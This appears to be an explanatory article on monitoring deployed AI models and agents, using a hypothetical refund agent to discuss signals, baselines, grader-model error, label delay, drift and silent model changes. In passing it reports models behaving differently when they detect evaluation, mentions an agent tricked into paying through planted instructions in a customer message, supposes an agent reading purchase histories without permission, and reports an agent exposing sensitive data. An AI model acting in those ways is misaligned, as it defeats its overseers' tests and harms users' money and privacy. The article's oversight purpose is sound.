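# Real-time signals for AI governance: detecting deviations in models and agents, linking them to context, and deciding when to review

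## What monitoring a deployed AI system involves

AI monitoring is the practice of measuring an AI system in use so that the people responsible for it notice when it changes or goes wrong. The system may be a single model, which is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, an X-ray or a card payment, into an output. It may also be an agent, which is software in which a model, now usually a large language model, picks a step towards a goal, carries it out and uses the result to pick the next one. Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as to search a database or send a payment. The software around the agent normally records each call in a log, which is a timestamped record of events.

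*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation, and defines monitoring as any measurement from then on, continuous or not. Monitoring predates modern AI. By 2008 software developers were settling on "DevOps", which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole life of a product, and "MLOps" later did the same for machine learning. Rao and colleagues think these tools supply only a small part of what newer systems need, partly because a language model can respond differently to the same instruction.

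Agents also change things. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for communications and media, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that the ability to update a customer database or make a payment makes an agent both useful and risky, and that people cannot monitor everything agents do at scale. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*.

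Suppose a large online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day, making one decision per request. The agent has tools for looking up an order, checking the shop's refund policy, issuing a refund, and escalating the case to a person. It gets 2% of its decisions wrong, or 200 a day, giving the customer more or less than the policy allows. Staff check 200 cases a day by hand. If they choose those cases at random, their sample will include about four of the day's wrong refunds (2% of 200), and nobody at the shop will look at the other 196 or so.

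### From an event to a decision

Suppose the agent starts issuing refunds without checking the policy. Monitoring can detect this from events. An event is a record of one thing the system did or that happened to it, such as a tool call, an answer to a customer, or an error from the payment service. A single event seldom proves much. A refund with no policy check just before it may be a fault, or the agent may have checked the policy five minutes earlier for the same customer.

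A signal is a measurement computed from events and used as evidence of the system's condition. For example, the shop could measure the share of refunds in the last hour that had no policy check. Interpreting that number requires a baseline to compare it with, such as the same share over the past month. If the difference is larger than ordinary variation explains, it is a deviation. If the signal meets a condition the shop has set, a program sends an alert to a person or another program.

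At that point, nobody knows what the deviation means. The agent may be right to skip the check because the shop began a promotion on Monday that lets any customer return shoes, or it may be carrying on without the policy tool because the tool has broken. Telling these apart takes context, meaning the facts people need to interpret an event, such as the agent's goal, its permissions, the software version and the steps that came before.

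Some alert conditions are also triggers, which the organisation sets in advance and which require someone to start a review or take another stated step. In a governance review, people with the authority to restrict, change, stop or continue the system examine what happened, decide what to do, and record why. The shop's reviewers might remove the agent's refund tool until an engineer repairs the policy check, or they might change nothing. A signal is actionable if it can change such a decision and someone has the authority and time to make it.

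*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) separates monitoring, which tracks how the system behaves, from a governance function that handles escalation, reassessment and any change in whether and how the system runs. The distinction is useful because an organisation can do one well and the other badly. For example, it may have detailed dashboards but no one on duty with permission to switch the agent off.

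### Evaluation, audit and incident reports

Before launch, the shop presumably ran its agent through a large set of test requests, and monitoring does not replace this pre-release evaluation. In the January 2026 edition of its framework, IMDA advises organisations to test agents beforehand for accuracy, adherence to policy and use of tools, then to roll them out gradually and monitor them continuously, since nobody can foresee every risk. Test conditions leave out much of what real customers do. In addition, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and may behave differently in the two, which makes a good test score from such a model weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

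The line between monitoring and auditing is much less clear. In ordinary usage, an audit is an examination at a chosen time, against set criteria, often by someone outside the team, whereas monitoring is continuous. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, stay fairly close to this usage. They audit offline and monitor while the system runs, checking the same sort of behavioural rules both ways. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe auditing as continuous, statistical monitoring of whether a system breaks its constraints. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) sets out a similar principle, that compliance should be a continuous signal from live operation rather than a one-off verdict.

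These are proposals for what auditing should become. Auditing in the older sense is still useful, because someone has to check whether the monitoring works, and the team that built it is poorly placed to judge that.

Incident reporting starts with a harm or a near miss, such as when a customer complains and a member of staff files a report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats such reports as one input to monitoring, along with data on how people integrate and use a model and data from the applications built on it. Reports alone would give an incomplete picture. One participant in the workshops behind NIST AI 800-4 complained that known incidents depend heavily on news coverage, and newspapers are unlikely to cover a failure such as 200 wrong refunds. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires both monitoring and the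 reporting of serious incidents for systems it classes as high-risk.

### What "real time" can mean

Another workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" People accept delays ranging from none to several days as "real time."

The earliest checks take place before an agent acts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a "policy engine", a program that intercepts each action an agent proposes and applies the organisation's rules to it before letting it proceed. For the refund agent, the rule might be that no payment goes out unless a policy check for that order came first. Checking afterwards can record a violation but cannot prevent it, so it is the fallback for systems in which nobody can intercept the action. Alamdari and colleagues report that using monitors to predict violations and step in before they happen significantly reduced the rate of violations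 by agents based on language models, while the agents mostly still managed their tasks.

Other signals exist only in the aggregate, so detecting them takes some minutes or an hour of events. That is too late for payments that have already gone out, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions. A fast alert limits how many more follow. Spread evenly over 24 hours, 10,000 requests come to about seven a minute. If a bad software update made every refund wrong, the shop would have about 70 wrong refunds after ten minutes, more than 800 after two hours, and 10,000 after a day. A two-hour delay is realistic. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for that long before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen.

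Some facts also arrive late whatever the shop does. The shop may learn whether a refund was right only when staff get to the case, or when the customer disputes it a week later. Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the research literature, where the correct answers that monitoring needs are often slow to arrive, expensive or missing. In any case, staff would need days of hand checks to detect a gradual rise in wrong refunds.

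Partnership on AI uses "real-time failure detection" more narrowly, for automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the matter to a person. The term covers the check before a payment and the alert within minutes, but not manual checks days later, which may be the only way to learn that the faster signals are missing something.

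### What practitioners lack: NIST AI 800-4

The fullest survey of the field's difficulties is NIST AI 800-4 (Rao et al., March 2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Center held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 attendees from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for members of the NIST AI Consortium with 157. These figures add up to 216, although the document elsewhere gives a total of over 250. The Center also conducted a literature review, which grew from 23 papers to 87. None is later than June 2025, so the review misses more than a year of work on agents.

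From this material the staff drew six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the invented refund agent.

| Category | What the shop might measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of refunds that are wrong |
| Operational | Response times, and outages of the payment service |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Attempts to trick the agent into paying, for instance through instructions in a customer's message |
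| Compliance | Whether refunds respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether agents of this kind leave some groups of shoppers worse off across the retail trade |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues admit. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, while the opposite was true of security. Both sources had comparatively little on operations and compliance.

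The complaints about functionality are the most relevant to how an event leads to a decision. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", so that a large enough departure from the baseline would trigger a correction or a review. They were often unsure what to measure or what the plan was once an anomaly turned up, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

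Monitoring fails at a different step depending on what is missing. Without a baseline, the refund team can't tell a deviation from normal variation. With a baseline but no threshold, the team notices a deviation only if somebody happens to look at the chart. With a threshold but no response plan, the team receives an alert and nobody acts on it.

It is harder to tell how common these gaps are. The organisers took notes but made no recordings, and two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme, which can reveal a problem but not how many organisations have it. Of the 157 people at the large workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems (they could pick several roles), so much of the testimony may come from people who study monitoring but do not run it. NIST AI 800-4 also sets no thresholds of its own, since it mainly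 lists problems. Singapore's framework does call for continuous monitoring with alert thresholds and failsafe mechanisms, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

### The argument for real-time signals

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, made its case for real-time detection in September 2025, and Srikumar and Nguyen pressed a similar one in July 2026. The two are not independent, since Srikumar is an author of both. Neither sets the case out premise by premise, but to reach the conclusion that an organisation should run real-time signals on a particular system, it needs something like these five:

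1. Something observable precedes the harm.
2. Monitoring can detect it in time to prevent or limit the harm.
3. People can recover the context of what the monitoring detected.
4. Someone with authority acts on it.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost.

For the refund agent, the first premise holds only if some sign, such as a missing policy check, appears in the events before a wrong payment or a run of them. Depending on the harm, "in time" may mean before a single payment or before the next thousand. The premise about context holds only if the shop's records can be used to distinguish the shoe promotion from the broken policy tool, which look identical in the hourly figure. The premise about authority mainly concerns the shop's staff rather than its software. The engineer who gets the alert at three in the morning must be allowed to remove the agent's access to the refund tool, or be able to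 wake someone who is.

Partnership on AI acknowledges that monitoring agents can add expenses comparable to those of deploying them, and that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm people with alerts or miss critical failures. But the expense can fall sharply. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of the AI developer Anthropic, whose automated filters for policy violations once added 23% to the computing cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the expensive analysis for the small part that looked risky.

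The comparison should also include alternatives to monitoring, such as capping the size of any refund the shop's agent may issue. Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that organisations should constrain agents instead of watching them, and reply that constraints work only against failures that somebody predicted.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all five together a chance of about 59% (0.9⁵). The premises may also hold for one kind of failure but not for another in the same system. For example, an agent that skips the policy check leaves a gap in the log, but an agent that always makes the check and misreads one clause of the policy produces the same sequence of tool calls as an agent that reads it correctly.

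## What a monitoring signal measures, and how well

A misread policy clause doesn't show up in tool calls, so a person or program has to check the refunds themselves. Which problems a signal can reveal depends on what the shop monitors, and the shop could monitor six kinds of things.

| What the signal observes | When it arrives | What it stands for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes: whether a refund turned out to be right | Days or weeks later, or never | The agent's real error rate | The cases with known outcomes may be unusual |
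| Outputs: the agent's decisions and messages, scored by a person or a program | Seconds to days | The quality of the work | The scorer makes mistakes |
| Inputs: the mix of requests, such as products, amounts and languages | At once | Whether the work resembles what the shop tested the agent on | The mix can change harmlessly, and the right answers can change while the mix stays the same |
| Actions: tool calls, such as refunds with no policy check | At once | Whether the agent follows the procedure | The right steps can end in a wrong decision |
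| Infrastructure: response times, errors and outages | At once | Whether the system is running | A fast, stable system can pay the wrong amounts |
| Complaints and corrections: disputes, and staff overruling the agent | Hours to weeks | Harm that people noticed | People do not notice or report every harm |

Most of the quick signals are proxies, which stand in for something harder to measure. A proxy can improve while the thing it stands for gets worse. A customer who gets too small a refund may well complain, but one who gets too large a refund probably won't. If the agent became steadily more generous, complaints might fall while wrong refunds rose.

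### Why true outcomes are late or missing

Calculating a model's accuracy requires correct answers to compare its outputs with, which researchers call "labels" or "ground truth". *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, treats the scarcity of labels as one of the field's main themes.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for a label the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. In medicine it can last months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) uses a simulation to test how such a wait affects an alert set to go off when the share of a model's positive predictions that are right falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alert went off soon after the decline began, but with delays realistic for mental-health outcomes, it had not gone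 off by the end of the simulation.

Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that in loan approval, only accepted or flagged cases receive a true outcome. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, the shop won't learn about some of the agent's wrong refusals, because those customers will shop elsewhere.

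A system's prediction can also change the outcome, which is a particular problem in clinics, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). If doctors successfully treat a patient because a model warned that the patient would get worse, the warning looks like a mistake. The same review describes a partial substitute for missing labels in medical imaging. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and a program compares them with the imaging model's predictions, though the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

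Inputs are available immediately and can reveal data drift, which is a change in the inputs a system receives. But if the inputs stay the same, they cannot reveal concept drift, which is a change in the correct output for a given input. Suppose the shop stops accepting worn shoes on Monday. The requests look just like last week's, but an agent still following the old policy is now wrong about some of them. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected the drift in every test that included a change in the inputs, but missed it when only the correct answers had changed.

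Input signals also raise alerts about harmless changes, such as a rush of gift returns in January. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a method that is meant to raise alerts only for changes that make a model worse, though its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that without some assumption of this kind, nobody can accurately estimate a model's loss of performance from unlabelled data.

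### What hand checks can replace

The shop's 200 daily hand checks supply labels within a day or so. Staff need to choose the cases at random so that the share of errors in the sample estimates the share among all 10,000 refunds. Picking refunds that look suspicious would find more errors but make that estimate unreliable.

If the error rate doubled to 4%, the daily sample would contain about eight wrong refunds instead of four. But even at 2%, chance will produce eight or more on roughly one day in twenty. A week of checks separates the two rates much better, because the expected totals are about 28 and 56 wrong refunds. Rare faults take far longer to find. Staff will come across a fault that affects one refund in 10,000 about once every 50 days.

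When outcomes arrive late, hand checks can therefore measure the overall error rate over a week or more instead. They can also uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. They cannot replace a check before each payment or an alert within the hour. If the shop checks a fixed share of cases, the work grows with the number of cases, a problem that Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring.

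The people checking make mistakes as well. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately read 80 test conversations with an ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, and in seven of their eight disagreements one reader had missed a real defect. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same pairs of research reports agreed only 58% of the time, although the test had just ten pairs. Refunds should be easier to judge because there is a written policy, and the shop could check this by having two members of staff judge some of the same cases.

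### Grader models as instruments with error

A grader model is an AI model that judges another model's outputs or actions. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. A grader could check all 10,000 of the shop's daily decisions against the policy, which staff could not do.

Suppose the grader flags 90% of wrong refunds and also, mistakenly, 5% of correct ones. The table gives the result for one day.

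| True error rate | Wrong refunds flagged | Correct refunds flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 670 (6.7%) |
| 4% | 360 of 400 | 480 of 9,600 | 840 (8.4%) |

The number of errors doubled, but the flagged share rose by only a quarter because most flags were false and their number hardly changed. Treating the flagged share as the error rate would give the wrong level and understate the relative increase.

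The shop can correct for this if it knows the grader's two error rates. Let *e* be the true share of wrong refunds and *f* the flagged share. Then

*f* = 0.90*e* + 0.05(1 − *e*) = 0.05 + 0.85*e*,

and therefore

*e* = (*f* − 0.05) / 0.85.

For a flagged share of 8.4%, the corrected estimate is (0.084 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.04, which matches the true rate of 4%. Rogan and Gladen published the general formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to grader models and adds confidence intervals.

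The 90% and the 5% have to come from a calibration set, a set of cases that both people and the grader have judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of items to test whether GPT-5.4 could tell similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The shop would find it harder to build a calibration set, because a day's random checks turn up far too few wrong refunds to establish that the grader catches 90% of them. It could add wrong refunds from past disputes. The formula allows the set to have a different mix of right and wrong refunds from the shop's usual mix, but only if the grader catches disputed errors as often as undisputed ones.

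When errors are rare, the correction is also imprecise. If the shop estimates the 5% from 200 correct refunds, that estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which becomes about 3.5 points on an error rate of 2%. If staff ignored the grader and checked 200 random refunds, the margin would be about 1.9 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected grader has its greatest advantage over the same number of human checks when about half the answers are right, and that the advantage also requires an accurate grader. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

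So the shop should probably rely on hand checks to estimate the error rate. The grader is better for detecting changes in that rate, because it reads every case. With 10,000 decisions a day, chance would normally move the flagged share by no more than about half a percentage point, so a rise from 6.7% to 8.4% would be obvious within a day. But any test for such a change depends on the grader staying the same.

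### How reliable graders are

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach quite different results, mostly because they set graders different tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), one of the more favourable, tested 54 graders on 1,994 items, each with three human labels. The human labellers agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Half the graders reached the study's top tier, including GPT-4.1, with a kappa of 0.792.

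*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathered 13 studies that reported a correlation between LLM graders' scores and experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the low values were concentrated in tasks such as judging open-ended counselling. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that graders often give different judgments when run again on the same item. On one collection of datasets, a single run of Llama 3.1 had a balanced accuracy of 59.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised this only to 61.4%. Newer and larger models generally did better.

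A grader can also be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

Overall agreement is a poor measure for the shop. If 98% of refunds are correct, a grader that approves everything will agree with staff 98% of the time and catch none of the wrong ones. The shop needs to know what share of the wrong refunds a grader catches. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this for an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, by comparing the agent's automatic quality gate with human readings of the transcripts. The gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another, which had 100 conversations. The conversations came from a test program that favoured complicated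 orders, so the gate might do better with ordinary customers.

No formula can correct a signal that is zero. If the flagged share is zero, the shop's correction gives an impossible error rate of about minus 6%.

### When the grader changes

Suppose the grader's supplier updates it, and it now flags 7% of correct refunds instead of 5%. The agent is still wrong 2% of the time, but the flagged share rises to about 8.7%, which the old correction converts to an error rate of 4.3%. The shop would start looking for a fault that did not exist. A change in the grader could also hide a real fault, which is worse. If the agent's error rate doubled to 4% just as the grader's false-flag rate fell from 5% to 3.2%, the flagged share would stay at 6.7% and nobody would notice.

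Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how much graders change between versions. The old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals, with the same instructions. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Gemma may have been stricter, though the difference was clear only on a small set of specially chosen proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals one identical score, but wrote a separate and specific justification for each. This problem did not occur with code reviews, so a grader that passes a test on one task may still fail on another.

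Zhang and Yang recommend running a new grader on a fixed set of cases from the same field before switching to it. This takes about 200 calls. If the scores have only shifted, the user can recalibrate. If the cases have changed order, the user has to rescore them or keep the old grader. If nearly everything gets the same score, the new grader is unusable for that task.

This precaution requires knowing that a change is coming, and suppliers can update a model without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the grader keep rescoring a fixed set of human-labelled cases alongside its normal work. Because the cases don't change, the grader must be the cause if their scores drift away from the human labels. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of items. With 200 fixed cases, and one rescored after every fifth item, the method detected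 the switch in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 items, or a little over an hour of the shop's traffic. With 50 cases, and one rescored after every twentieth item, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs. On a second dataset, it detected the switch in 50 of 60 runs with 200 cases. The shop would need to relabel its fixed cases whenever the refund policy changed, because the method depends on the human labels staying valid.

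Replacing the model inside the shop's agent can make the correction wrong even if the grader stays the same, because a grader may judge one model's work more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and about 22 with another. The uncorrected scores were less wrong, putting Gemma about 13 and 12 points behind. Fiedler advises measuring a grader's error rates separately for each model and reporting them with confidence intervals.

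### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that people use as a target stops being a good measure. Suppose the shop's managers tell its engineers to bring down the flagged share. The engineers could do so by making the agent more accurate, but also by adjusting its explanations until the grader accepts them or by making the grader more lenient. People outside the shop adapt too. Solozobov notes that fraudsters change their methods while keeping their transactions looking normal.

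Gains specific to one grader may appear only after sustained tuning against it. Zhang and Yang had proposals revised over six rounds and found no moderate or large improvement that was specific to the grader used. But six rounds is very few, and a shop might tune its agent against the same grader for months. Zhang and Yang also cite several studies in which people or programs did exploit imperfect measures.

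A better reply is to keep one measure that nobody optimizes for. The shop can continue checking random refunds by hand, without setting a target for the result or using those cases to tune the agent. If the flagged share falls while the hand-checked error rate stays at 2%, the grader has stopped measuring what it used to. Goodhart's law is therefore a much stronger argument against rewarding people for a good reading than against using the signal as an alarm.

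### The streetlight effect

Monitoring teams may track what is easy to log rather than the problems they need to find. For example, response times and crashes are easier to quantify than a misread policy clause.

The ordering agent's gate, for example, failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent did not respond. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. The grader's form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes affected the gate, because nobody had connected the two.

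Signals that are easy to collect are useful because they detect real faults, such as a crashed agent, but they should not be treated as a measure of everything else. The shop could list the harms it wants to prevent and identify which signal would change if each one happened. If no signal would change, the shop needs a new one or more manual checks. Reading whole conversations is slow, but Zhang and colleagues found the 23 defects that way.

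Some of what matters leaves no record to read. To learn whether customers understood a refusal, the shop would have to ask them.

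## Deviation: measured against which baseline

Suppose 32% of Monday's refunds went out without a policy check. Whether that counts as a deviation depends on the baseline. People who disagree about whether an AI system has got worse are often comparing it with different baselines.

### Four baselines on one Monday

The shop can compare its agent's behavior against four baselines. A written specification sets out what should happen, such as a policy check before every payment. The agent's own past shows what usually happens. Comparable systems, such as an agent doing the same job at a sister shop, show what happens under similar conditions. The shop can also work out what a competent agent would do given the agent's current goal and instructions.

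On a normal day, the agent issues 3% of its refunds without a policy check. On Monday the shoe promotion begins, and the shop tells the agent that shoe refunds no longer need a check. Shoes make up 30% of that day's refunds.

| Baseline | Expected share without a check | Is Monday's 32% a deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule, which nobody updated for the promotion | 0% | Yes |
| The agent's past month | 3% | Yes |
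| A sister shop's agent, with the same promotion | 33% | No |
| The present goal | 32% (all shoes, plus the usual 3% of everything else) | No |

The previous Friday's share of 3% was normal compared with the agent's past behavior, but it still deviated from the written rule, and the shop had got used to that.

A specification covers only what somebody thought to write down, and it goes out of date, as it did here. The agent's past behavior is easy to collect, but it includes any faults the agent already had. Comparing the agent with the one at the sister shop helps little if both run on the same model and go wrong together. The present goal explains Monday best of the four, because it also predicts which refunds should lack a check. If refunds for coats and toys lacked checks too, the promotion would not explain them, and the policy tool might have broken. But this baseline depends on a correct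 record of the goal and on someone knowing what the goal implies, which is harder for an agent with open-ended tasks than for one that handles refunds.

### Data drift, concept drift and behavioural drift

A baseline can show that something changed without showing what changed. Let *x* be a request, including everything the agent can find out about it, and let *y* be the correct decision. Data drift is a change in *p*(*x*), which is how often each kind of request arrives. Concept drift is a change in *p*(*y* given *x*), which is how likely each decision is to be correct for a given kind of request.

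Neither term describes the agent. For that we need a third quantity, *q*(*a* given *x*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it receives request *x*. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in *q* while the agent's assigned goal stays the same. The error rate depends on all three:

error rate = Σ *p*(*x*) · *e*(*x*),

where the sum runs over every kind of request, and *e*(*x*) is the chance that the agent's decision on it differs from the correct one.

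Say 90% of requests are simple and the agent gets 1% of them wrong, while 10% are complicated and it gets 11% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. It could rise to about 3% in three ways:

- Complicated requests become 20% of the total (data drift).
- The shop stops accepting worn shoes, which are 1% of requests, and the agent goes on paying for them (concept drift).
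- The agent starts misreading dates, and its error rate on simple requests rises from 1% to 2.1% (behavioural drift).

The hand checks would show the same 3% in each case, but the fix would differ. The shop might send more complicated requests to staff, give the agent the new policy, or look for whatever changed in the agent.

People also use "drift" loosely for lower performance, lost capability or a broken rule, though each of these can occur without the others. Capability is what a system can do when prompted the right way, whereas behaviour is what it does.

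| What happened | A case where it happens alone |
|---|---|
| Data drift | A heatwave doubles the share of requests about sandals, which the agent handles as well as anything else |
| Concept drift | The shop stops accepting worn shoes and starts accepting opened cosmetics. The agent has always paid for both, in equal numbers, so its error rate stays the same |
| Lower performance | The payment service starts losing 1% of the refunds that the agent correctly issued |
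| Changed behaviour | The agent starts looking up every order twice, and reaches the same decisions |
| Lost capability | A new version of the model cannot read Portuguese, but no customer writes in Portuguese that month |
| Broken rule | Since launch, the agent has read customers' purchase histories without permission, and its decisions are no worse for it |

The case of lower performance must involve something other than the agent's decisions, because under the formula those decisions cannot get worse on average unless *p*(*x*), *p*(*y* given *x*) or *q* changes. The lost capability would not show up in any signal from live requests, so the shop would have to test for it.

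### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A public dispute in 2023 centred on the difference between capability and behaviour. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. In one widely shared result, GPT-4 was asked whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, and it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

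Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that every number in the test was prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. In their view, neither version was testing for primes, and the change was in the default guess. The March version would list the divisors to try, then answer without trying them.

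Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version got about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, well above guessing. The June version got about 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites right.

The two groups tested the March version on different composites, which would explain why their findings seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half would have been even numbers, which are easy to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise only the easy composites.

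The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. This is a clear change in behaviour, but to show that the June version could no longer do the reasoning, someone would have had to try many other prompts. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the capability to survive because models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly changes behaviour. That argument is weaker for current models, which learn more of their skills after pre-training. However, their main claim was only that the paper contained no evidence of a lost capability, and I think that claim still holds after the revised test.

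The coding results better show how a baseline can mislead. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, and once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%.

It was still a problem for anyone whose software ran the code directly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability, because instructions that used to work may stop working. The distinction matters mainly for fixing the problem, because users can often get around changed behaviour by rewriting their instructions.

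Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary variation, which is easy to forget. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

### When a supplier changes the model

The March and June versions had different labels, so anyone could tell them apart. If the shop's supplier replaced the model but kept the name, the shop's records would show no change of version, and its baseline would describe a model it no longer uses.

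To look for such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent the same tiny request every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where suppliers offer a particular model. Over about four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a shop that relies on one endpoint might expect roughly one a year.

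That figure is uncertain because nobody confirmed the changes. Two suppliers told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details, and two did not reply. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial one in how the system splits text into pieces. The test may also have missed gradual changes, because it compared each day's responses with the previous day's.

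A follow-up by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), compared later responses with a fixed sample collected at the start. It found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, a higher rate than in the earlier study, though over a much shorter period. One of the eight matches a publicly recorded change in January 2026, when the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

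They call the replacement "entirely different", while Together AI's *Deprecations* page lists it as an upgrade in the same lineage. Under the company's policy, an upgrade takes over the old name after three days' notice, whereas customers have to switch to a "new model" themselves. Whether such a change is silent therefore depends partly on whether customers read the notices. *You've Changed* (2025), which proposes another detection method, argues that suppliers should document every change so that developers know where to look when an application behaves differently.

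Two other suppliers' endpoints for a DeepSeek model also changed, possibly because of a replacement like one Together AI had announced. If so, a customer comparing those two suppliers might have seen both change and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Suppliers also change a model's answers by accident. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), this affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations missed the problem, and the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Comparison with a comparable system might have helped reveal the fault, because the affected share of requests on Amazon's platform never exceeded 0.18%.

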